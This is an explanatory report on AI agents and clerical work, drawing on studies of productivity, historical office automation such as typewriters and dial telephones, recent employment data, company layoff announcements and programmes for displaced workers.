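Randomized evidence on agents in real offices is still scarce. A trial like Microsoft's would randomly give some clerks an agent and measure all their work for several months, including the tasks they didn't delegate. Without such a trial, a firm can make a rough estimate by multiplying the percentage of time saved per task by the share of the week that the delegated tasks used to take. A clerk who delegates tasks that used to fill 10% of a 40-hour week saves about 3.5 hours if the saving is 87%, and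 about 50 minutes if it is 20%. An agent can therefore be several times faster than a person at its tasks and still save the office less time than Copilot saved on email, if people delegate little work.

### Why the savings may not reach the accounts

To turn saved time into money, a firm has to pay for fewer hours or sell more work. Saving 1.4 hours a week doesn't easily lead to either, because it is only about 17 minutes a day, probably in pieces of a few minutes each. About 29 people would have to save that much to equal one full-time job, and they would have to be able to cover each other's work. A department of ten clerks saves 14 hours a week in total, but each clerk still has to answer the phone and staff a desk.

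*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations, including office clerks and accountants. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour Danish week, which is close to what Microsoft's software recorded. But neither earnings nor recorded hours changed in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

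Dillon and colleagues say their results are consistent with this. Workers may be eager to use a tool that makes their day easier even if it doesn't change their pay. The Danish study looks at pay and hours, so it can't show whether employers gained in other ways, such as better letters or quicker replies. It also ends before many offices had agents, so it is weak evidence about what agents will do.

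Saving time on one step can also create a backlog at the next. Oliver, in *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?*, argues that AI has moved the bottleneck in accounting from preparing work to reviewing it, and that firms are short of people with enough experience to review. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the reasoning is sound. If a bookkeeper prepares twice as many monthly accounts but her manager can't review more than before, clients don't receive any more of them.

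The gain shrinks further when only some workers use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that people use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do so. If four clerks in a department of ten use Copilot and each saves two hours a week, the department saves eight hours out of 400, or 2%. Normal weekly changes in workload can easily hide a saving of that size.

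## What did earlier office machines do to clerical jobs?

Agents are too new for anyone to know their long-run effect on jobs, but earlier office machines have much longer records. The typewriter created a large clerical occupation, which the personal computer later shrank. Automatic telephone switching eliminated most operators' jobs in city after city, yet young women who reached working age there afterwards were about as likely to have a job as those before them.

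### Three forces

Whether automating a task cuts jobs depends on three forces:

- Displacement: a machine does work that people used to do, so the same output needs fewer hours.
- Demand: the service gets cheaper, so customers want more of it.
- New and remaining tasks: people spend their time on work the machine can't do, or on work that didn't exist before. Economists call this reinstatement.

Suppose a billing company has 100 clerks and buys software that cuts the labour per invoice by 30%. It now needs only 70 clerks for the same invoices. To keep all 100 busy, it must process 43% more invoices (1/0.7 = 1.43). If wages make up 60% of its costs and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 18%. Each 1% price cut would then have to bring in about 2.4% more business, which is a lot for a service that most customers buy only because they have to. If volume rises by 20% instead, the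 company needs 84 clerks. The other 16 keep their jobs only if it finds them other work, such as chasing late payers.

The output growth needed to keep employment level rises steeply as machines save more labour. If labour per invoice falls by 50%, output must double, and if it falls by 80%, output must grow fivefold.

According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that first appeared after 1970. But the new jobs often go to people other than those who lost the old ones.

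### Typists and secretaries

Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in an economics newsletter, describes how the typewriter raised demand for written documents. People write about 30 words a minute by hand, while a contest showed that typists could reach 100. At those speeds a page takes 70% less labour, so output had to more than triple to keep the same number of people busy. The number of pages must have grown much more than that, because typists and secretaries rose from less than 0.5% of American employment in 1900 to 3% in 1950. Firms could now afford written accounts of meetings, telephone calls and sales.

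The computer had the opposite effect. Financial clerks, typists and secretaries, and other back-office workers such as data entry clerks together peaked at 12.7% of American workers in 1980 and fell to 6.8% by 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' category of office and administrative support is wider, since it also includes customer service representatives and mail carriers. Offices surely produce more documents than ever, so weak demand for them is unlikely to explain the decline. Computers let people correct a page without retyping it and copy it for free, and managers began to type their own letters. Some of the typing therefore moved to other workers, and demand for more documents no longer meant demand for more typists.

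The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* lists 241,000 jobs for "word processors and typists" in 2002 and projects 148,000 for 2012, a fall of 39%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2004) expected computers, optical scanning and voice recognition to reduce demand for these workers. The actual fall was probably steeper. FRED's *Employed full time*, a household survey series, shows the number of full-time typists falling 65%, from 257,000 in 2002 to 90,000 in 2012. The two sources count differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two falls.

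By 2025, 40,400 of these jobs remained, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* projects 26,500 for 2035. The decline since 2002 averages about 7.5% a year. According to the Daily Herald, the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, a slower decline of about 2.5% a year. The secretary figures also come from the household survey, so they aren't comparable with the employer survey's 3.3 million for May 2025.

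### Bookkeepers and analysts

The number of bookkeeping clerks fell while better-paid work with numbers grew. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) estimates that the United States had 1.62 million bookkeeping and accounting clerks in 1980 and 1.11 million in 2018. Its figures imply that clerical work fell from 16.2% of employment to about 12.5% over the same period. Professionals rose from 16% to about 22%, and managers from 12.6% to about 16.6%. These two growing groups include accountants and financial analysts.

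The electronic spreadsheet probably contributed to both trends. Before it, someone who wanted to know how a 5% price rise would affect next year's budget had to recalculate every total by hand. A spreadsheet does this instantly, so managers can ask for ten versions, and somebody has to build and interpret them. Demand grew for people who interpret figures and fell for people who record them. However, these broad totals don't show how much of the change came from spreadsheets and how much from other causes, such as the growing number of graduates.

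Bookkeeping software and shared calendars continued the trend. *Decline in office and administrative support work* (2022), by the business research group The Conference Board, reports that employment fell by 10.3% for financial clerks and 8.7% for secretaries between 2012–16 and 2017–21. The group attributes these declines to software, but the later period also includes the pandemic.

### Telephone operators

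Telephone operators used to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In the late 1910s AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began to replace them with mechanical switches that callers controlled with a dial. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. They dated each changeover from company archives and local newspapers, then used census records to compare the 261 cities with the rest. After a city switched to dial, the number of young women working as operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

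To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, the researchers used online family trees to follow them to the next census, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that hadn't switched. Ten years later:

- Operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, which cuts the usual rate by about a third.
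- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
- Those who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

The next cohort did better. About 40% of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 had a job, and the switch did not measurably change that share. (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.) Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the shares in restaurant and secretarial work rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points. The youngest were more likely to work in restaurants, and their typical occupation paid about 2% less.

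The finding of no lost employment has a wide margin of error. The evidence against a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs narrowly misses the usual standards of statistical significance.

Feigenbaum and Gross favour new work as the explanation for the recovery, since most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper calls don't explain it, because the switches raised productivity only slightly. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so it may depend on growing employers who want the kind of workers who become available.

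Much of this did not show up in national totals for a decade. By 1930, 32% of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials, but the telephone industry employed 182,000 operators, up from 135,000 in 1920, because the network was growing so fast. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,500 telephone operators.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

The switches took over most of an operator's work, but office machines usually take over only part of a job. Autor and Thompson of MIT argue that the effect depends on whether that part takes more or less skill than the rest. Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018.

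| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Mostly simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic | Mostly skilled tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices |
| What remained | Complex reconciliation, solving problems | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
| Average hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) |
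| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain, so those tasks determine how many people qualify and how much the job pays, as in Gans's example of the accounting clerk. Pay can also rise in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model when a machine takes over part of a job, but there it rises because the worker has more time for the rest.

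Pay rose by roughly 25% across all occupations over these years, so accounting clerks' pay rose only about 10% relative to the average worker's. Inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30% relative to the average.

To test the model more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They rated a task as more skilled if its description used rare words that mostly occur in one field, such as "encryption", and less skilled if it used everyday words. They then used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings across the two years, to find which had disappeared and which were new. The method underrates managers' skill because their tasks are described in vague terms, such as "prepare plans", which score low.

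The estimated effects, with each type of change considered separately, were:

| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill required rises by 0.1 standard deviations | Up about 1.8% | Down about 5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | Up about 3.3% | Up about 14% |

The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on employment. Autor and Thompson calculated how the skill required in each occupation would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished after 1977. Pay later rose in the occupations where the calculation predicted more skill, and fell where it predicted less. For employment, the predicted pattern appeared only after they dropped four occupations with extreme job losses, including telephone operators. Their model assumes that some work always remains for people, and in those four occupations very little did. Typists were left out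 of the calculation because all their tasks in 1977 were routine, so removing those tasks would have left nothing to measure.

Demand could also explain part of the pattern. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became. The Conference Board attributes the growth in stock clerks to online shopping, which would have required more of them even if the job had stayed just as skilled. The pay figures are also averages, so if the least experienced accounting clerks left, average pay would rise even if nobody who stayed got a raise. The researchers couldn't reliably separate this effect from actual raises.

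Rising skill requirements also explain only a small part of the clerical decline. They rose faster in clerical work than in any other group of occupations, by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade. By the estimates above, that would have cut clerical employment by about 6% between 1980 and 2018, but the clerical share of all employment fell by about 23%.

The same task can be simple in one job and skilled in another. Drafting routine letters is a side task for an executive assistant, who may become more valuable if an agent does it. For a clerk who mainly answers customers' letters, drafting is the skilled part of the job.

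### How agents differ from these machines

Agents can do a wider range of work than earlier office machines. A dial telephone could connect a call but not type a letter, so young women who would have become operators could become typists instead. An agent can answer an enquiry, write the letter and update the accounts, so it may reduce demand in several related occupations at once. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) attribute this breadth to AI's ability to learn from examples how to do things that people can't fully explain, whereas earlier machines followed rules that somebody had to write down. Agents could also affect more workers. Telephone operators were about 2% of working women in 1920, while office and administrative support employs about one in nine American workers today.

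Agents also improve faster than earlier office machines did, as their scores on Zapier's test showed during 2026. A clerk who retrains for work that agents do badly may find that they do it well a year later.

AI agents also need little new equipment. They can use the programs an office already has, so even a small firm can try one within days. Converting a telephone exchange to dial took two to three years, because the company had to get approval from regulators, install the switches, hand out dial telephones and draw up new directories.

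### What looks the same

Reorganisation was slow even when the technology was ready. Mechanical telephone switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T did not finish installing it until 1978, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*. At first the machines were no better or cheaper than operators. Later, the main obstacle was that operators' work was connected to nearly every other part of the business. Clerical work has similar connections, so a firm that gives its invoices to an agent must also decide who approves payments, who answers suppliers' questions and who checks for anything odd.

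Jobs can also disappear without dismissals. Up to 40% of AT&T's operators left each year. At that rate, 78% would have left within three years if the company had stopped hiring, about the share it expected the switches to replace in large cities. But a manual exchange needed its operators until the day it switched to dial, and many of them then lost their jobs at once.

An office can hand work to agents gradually and leave vacancies unfilled as people retire or move on. If one clerk in ten leaves each year, a department can shrink by 7.5% a year, the rate at which the number of typists has fallen since 2002, without dismissing anybody. This protects older clerks, who lost the most in the telephone case, but leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first office job.

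## Are clerical jobs disappearing, and who is most at risk?

Secretarial jobs in the United States are disappearing no faster than they did before ChatGPT. But the number of customer service jobs, which barely changed until 2023, fell by nearly 5% in each of the next two years. Firms are also hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, clerical and otherwise, and economists disagree about how much of that drop in hiring AI has caused.

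### Before and after ChatGPT

Computers have been reducing clerical work since about 1980, so a fall in clerical jobs since 2022 is, by itself, weak evidence that AI is replacing clerical workers. The number of secretaries, for example, fell by an average of 2.5% a year between 2004 and 2024. If AI is having an effect, jobs should be declining faster than before, or declining in occupations that used to be stable.

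In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect. Together they have about 10 million jobs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Seven are clerical. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* lists the rest, including paralegals, translators, models and several kinds of sales representative. The changes below come from the bureau's employer survey.

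| Occupations | Change in jobs, May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|
| All occupations | +0.8% |
| The 18 AI-related occupations | −0.2% |
| The same group without medical secretaries | −1.6% |
| Customer service representatives | −4.8% (130,180 jobs) |
| Secretaries, except medical, legal and executive | −1.8% (31,030 jobs) |

The 1.8% fall among general secretaries reported by the Daily Herald is smaller than their average yearly loss over the previous two decades, though the older figures come from a different survey. Customer service accounts for most of the group's decline. In earlier editions of the employer survey, customer service had between 2.8 and 2.9 million jobs every year from 2019 to 2023, so its recent fall is a change from those stable years.

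The percentages in the table imply that the number of medical secretaries grew by something like 125,000, or 15%, in a year, from roughly 830,000 in 2024. An ageing population needs more appointments, but that is a very large increase. Some employers may have begun to class general secretaries in clinics as medical secretaries, which would exaggerate both the growth in medical secretaries and the decline in general ones.

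The survey is also slow to show change, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines six rounds of questionnaires spread over three years. The 2024 and 2025 editions therefore have four rounds in common. If many firms reorganised their call centres in early 2025, the survey would show only part of the effect, and customer service jobs may have fallen by more than 4.8%.

### The official forecast

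The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4%, or 752,100 jobs, by 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). That is the worst outlook of any major occupational group, and the bureau expects total employment to grow by 3.5% over the same decade. Medical secretaries are again an exception. Earlier projections had their employment growing by 4% between 2024 and 2034, the Associated Press reported.

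TechInformed reports the forecast for customer service as a loss of 5%, or 141,800 jobs, over ten years. The occupation lost 130,180 jobs in the year before the forecast begins. For the forecast to be right, losses would have to slow to an average of about 14,000 jobs a year.

That could happen if firms have already automated the easy enquiries. But the forecast probably underestimates AI's effects by design. The Bureau of Labor Statistics told the National Academies that it builds these effects into its projections "conservatively", and its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes any employment effects as highly uncertain. The projections assume a gradual, long-run trend, so they can't be expected to capture a sudden change.

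The labour market as a whole shows no sign of collapse. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, and employers added 165,000 jobs that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, as described in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

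The same report puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below where it would be if its 2005 to 2019 growth had continued. This is much weaker evidence than the 700,000 figure, because the pre-pandemic trend might not have lasted. The report also says that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap.

### What executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. More than half of the firms had already invested in AI. The executives reported little overall effect on employment in the near term, but said that routine clerical roles were declining and demand for skilled technical staff was rising. Executives at larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while those at smaller ones expected modest gains.

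Total employment can hold steady while clerks lose their jobs. If a firm cuts ten clerks and hires ten technicians, its headcount doesn't change, but few of the clerks are likely to get the technical jobs.

The executives also thought AI had raised productivity more than their firms' own figures showed. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference to a delay before the gains turn into revenue. That may be right, but the executives could also be overestimating, as the British civil servants did when they guessed how much time Copilot had saved them. If the delay is the reason, measured productivity should catch up over the next year or two.

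Executives' forecasts about jobs have been inaccurate so far. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of McKinsey's annual survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The survey is good evidence of what managers intend and which roles they consider expendable, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs AI has removed.

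### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show which workers within an occupation are worst affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou's AI exposure scores.

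Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the number aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

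The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs have become less likely to leave or be dismissed, and the drop is at least as large as among young people elsewhere. Base pay has not diverged between the two groups. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly work on tasks with it.

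The 19% figure covers programmers and other exposed workers as well as clerks. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports the same pattern among customer service representatives in the ADP data, with fewer young workers and stable or growing numbers of older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which include many clerical jobs.

The older representatives' stability is hard to reconcile with the employer survey, in which the occupation as a whole shrank by 4.8% in a year. The choice of firms probably explains part of the difference. The ADP sample contains only firms that survived the whole period, which excludes any call centre that closed in 2024, and these firms tend to be larger and to grow faster than average. The researchers acknowledge that the gap is bigger in their sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement*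 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarises the work, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, three sectors that employ many clerks.

### Could something else explain it?

Interest rates began to rise in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, this time controlling for other differences between them.

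| Differences between occupations allowed for | Shortfall for ages 22 to 25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference in this test. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8-point gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so it is hard to tell from the data whether AI is doing entry-level work or employers have become less interested in hiring new graduates for some other reason. Adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks. The researchers suspect this, and they present their results as descriptions, not as estimates of what AI caused.

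*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses unemployment risk and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Exposed occupations seem to do worse after ChatGPT's launch, but AI exposure explains nothing further once the analysis includes the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that interest rates affect hiring generally and don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. They add that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

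The two results conflict less than they appear to, because unemployment statistics usually classify people by their last occupation. Someone looking for a first job has no last occupation, so a hiring freeze can keep her out of clerical work without raising the unemployment rate for clerks.

Young workers in exposed industries also fell behind around earlier recessions, before generative AI existed, which makes it harder to attribute the recent gap to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young with older workers in exposed industries, then subtracted the same comparison for other industries. In state employment records up to the end of 2025, the young in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% for 2008–09.

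So employers can employ fewer young people in these jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. But there has been no recession since 2022, and the recent gap is larger than in most other periods without a downturn. In the two recessions, exposed industries also lost older workers, whereas this time the number of older workers rose slightly. Both differences are consistent with an AI effect but don't prove one. The household survey is little help here because the gap is about 12% when the analysis compares national totals, but only 2% when it gives every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

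Offshoring is a rival explanation, especially for clerical jobs, because work that can be done from home can often be done from abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results hold up when they consider outsourcing, but a customer service job disappears from American statistics whether it moves abroad or is automated. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation could be done remotely. This could reflect offshoring or employers' reluctance to train beginners remotely.

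Fairlie and Wu's main result was that graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. However, a graduate who wanted an office job and took one in a restaurant counts as employed. Young people may find other work, possibly worse paid, as in the cities that lost their telephone operators. An analysis by the Yale Budget Lab in October also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

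Results from other countries are just as mixed. Meng and Chen cite French records in which firms both hire and dismiss fewer young people in highly exposed jobs, the same pattern as in the ADP data. In Sweden, the law encourages firms to lay off their newest staff first, so young workers would lose out in any downturn. In Denmark, where earnings and hours hadn't changed by 2024, workplaces that adopted AI did not cut back on young staff more than other workplaces did. SIEPR notes British evidence of weaker hiring of young people.

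There is less evidence about clerks in poorer countries. Employers in India expect their largest job losses over the next five years to be among data entry clerks and administrative assistants, according to PTI's *Data entry clerks, administrative assistants to see max job losses* (2026), but this is a forecast and deserves the same caution as McKinsey's.

### Announced cuts and what followed

Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks such announcements. This count may be too high because some firms blame AI rather than falling sales, which sounds worse, or too low because it misses jobs lost when firms leave vacancies unfilled without announcing it.

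A firm's later actions are more informative. Most of the cases below are in customer support, which also had the steepest fall in the employer survey.

| Firm | What it announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a Swedish payments company | In February 2024, that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents | In May 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and it began recruiting people again. By late 2025 it put the assistant's work at more than 850 agents |
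| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | In July 2025, 45 customer service jobs cut after it introduced an AI voice system | In August it reversed the decision and apologised |
| Salesforce, an American software company | In September 2025, support staff reduced from 9,000 to about 5,000 | It said that it had moved hundreds of them to other jobs |
| IBM | In May 2025, that agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff | Its total employment had grown, because it hired more programmers and salespeople |
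| Amazon | In October 2025, 14,000 office jobs cut, in a memo that stressed the importance of AI | Days later its chief executive said that the cuts were not really about AI, at least not yet |

The Australian case is the clearest reversal. The bank had said that its voice system reduced the number of calls, but the staff union said that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones. The bank, which had treated a forecast of the workload as a result, then admitted that its assessment had been inadequate and that the jobs were not redundant.

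Klarna only partly reversed its shift to AI customer support. It brought people back for customers who wanted them, while the AI assistant's share of the work kept growing, so the reversal does not prove that AI can't replace support staff.

Salesforce's cut is the largest here. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites CNBC's report of it, in which the chief executive, Marc Benioff, says he needs "less heads". Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits with the saving, so the announcement also advertised its own product. Even so, its support staff shrank by more than 40%, and there is no public sign that the company has restored the jobs.

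A case outside clerical work shows how hard it is to tell whether AI caused job cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and a firm that grew so much during the pandemic might have made deep cuts even without AI.

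### Who would find it hardest to change jobs

Losing a job does far more harm to some people than to others. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, scored 356 occupations on what they call adaptive capacity. The score combines four things that affect how well people recover from losing a job:

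- Savings, measured by the typical worker's net liquid wealth. Someone with money in the bank can wait for a suitable job.
- Transferable skills, with more weight on skills that growing occupations use.
- Location. People in densely populated areas have more employers within reach.
- Age, measured by the share of workers aged 55 or over.

The researchers put the measures on a common scale and combined them, then looked for occupations in the top quarter for exposure to AI and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. These occupations employ 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workforce the study covers, and 86% of them are women. But 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as law, financial management and software development.

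Four occupations account for nearly all of the 6.1 million: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million), receptionists (965,000) and medical secretaries (831,000). Medical secretary jobs are growing quickly, so the list reflects how workers would fare if they lost their jobs, not how likely they are to lose them. Customer service representatives, who have lost the most jobs, aren't on the list, probably because they are younger on average.

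The estimated number of vulnerable workers depends on the method. Another version of the underlying paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), covers 300 occupations and counts 3.3 million. Moving a single occupation the size of general office clerks across the cut-off would account for most of the 2.8 million difference between the two estimates. "Several million, mostly women in clerical jobs" is a safer summary than either number.

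CBS News reports Anthropic's finding that people in jobs more exposed to AI tend to be older, female, more educated and better paid, but clerks fit only part of that description. Customer service representatives earn an average of $46,590 a year, a third less than the average for all occupations. Lower pay leaves less to save, and people with less savings are less able to turn down a bad job.

The payroll data show that young people are failing to get hired, while older staff mostly keep their jobs. But older clerks who do lose their jobs have a harder time finding work than younger ones. Manning and colleagues cite a finding that, after layoffs in the Great Recession, people aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

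Vulnerable workers make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment, depending on the metropolitan area. The share is highest in smaller places in the Mountain West and Midwest, in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Carson City, Nevada. Universities and state governments employ many clerks, and clerks who lose those jobs in a small town may have no other large office to apply to.

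The score is less reliable if agents spread quickly, because it draws on evidence about people who lost a job while similar jobs still existed elsewhere. A payroll clerk's skills transfer easily to bookkeeping, but that helps only while employers are hiring bookkeepers. If agents reduce demand for both jobs, even people with good scores could struggle, as Manning and colleagues acknowledge.

### What helps people who lose office jobs

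No trial has tested a programme for office workers displaced by AI, so the evidence comes from other groups. Results for retraining vary widely. A large randomised evaluation of the American government's main job programme found that individual help from staff raised earnings, but access to training funds did not within 30 months.

Training for a particular industry has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, teach them skills that local employers want and help them find work, and found that the programmes raised earnings by between about a tenth and a third. These programmes chose motivated, low-paid jobseekers, who may not resemble a 58-year-old secretary. Some also trained people for computer support, which Anthropic now ranks among the ten most exposed occupations, so anyone designing a programme today would need to check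 whether the new jobs are safer than the old ones.

Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and income support for Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on luck. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly advantage shrank to zero by the end of that period.

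Under wage insurance, the government makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. The same trade programme offered people aged 50 or over half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received $6,000 a year until reaching the limit during the second year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the minimum age. They found that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, and that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

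This is encouraging for older clerks, since the insurance helped the age group that finds it hardest to get back to work. But it covered only job losses due to trade, so an office worker replaced by software would not have qualified, and the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Such insurance also helps only if lower-paid jobs are available.

Sweden has the most developed system for moving laid-off office staff to new employers. Employers fund job security councils, which offer advice and training as soon as someone receives notice. The OECD found in 2015 that more than 85% of displaced Swedish workers had a new job within a year, but nobody has shown how much of this high rate is due to the councils and how much to a healthy labour market.

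Firms can also avoid dismissals by leaving vacancies unfilled, though this shuts out beginners. Klarna went from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly by stopping recruitment as people left. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, and hardly changed elsewhere.

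Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, thinks full employment is the best protection, according to Irwin and Brown. He wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. The history of telephone operators gives some support to his view of full employment, since the next cohort recovered less well during the Great Depression.

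### How quickly could the jobs go?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI will displace workers quickly. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and in January 2026 he warned of "unusually painful" disruption. Amodei sells the technology and benefits if people think it is powerful, though warning about job losses is an unusual way to promote it. Fairlie and Wu note that Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, and Bill Gates have also expressed fears for young people entering the workforce.

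The main argument that clerical job losses could come quickly is that AI agents are so new. The payroll data end in June 2026. In April the best model completed under 10% of the tasks on Zapier's test, so nearly all the employment evidence comes from offices that had chat assistants at most. Completion rates have since risen several times over. If Demirer and colleagues are right that firms hand over several steps at once when AI crosses a threshold, the jobs data could show little effect until shortly before a large change.

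Recessions may also affect when clerical jobs disappear. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly nine tenths of the routine jobs that America lost after the mid-1980s disappeared within a year or so of a recession. Firms seem to put off painful reorganisation until falling sales force them to act, and few have had to since 2022. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Goldman Sachs economists hold a version of this view. They regard the wave of AI layoffs as delayed and expect the current pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year.

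Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years, because firms would find AI profitable for only about 5% of tasks. His estimate predates working AI agents and is probably too low now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects a slow decline in clerical jobs, and Humlum and Vestergaard stress how little has changed in Denmark.

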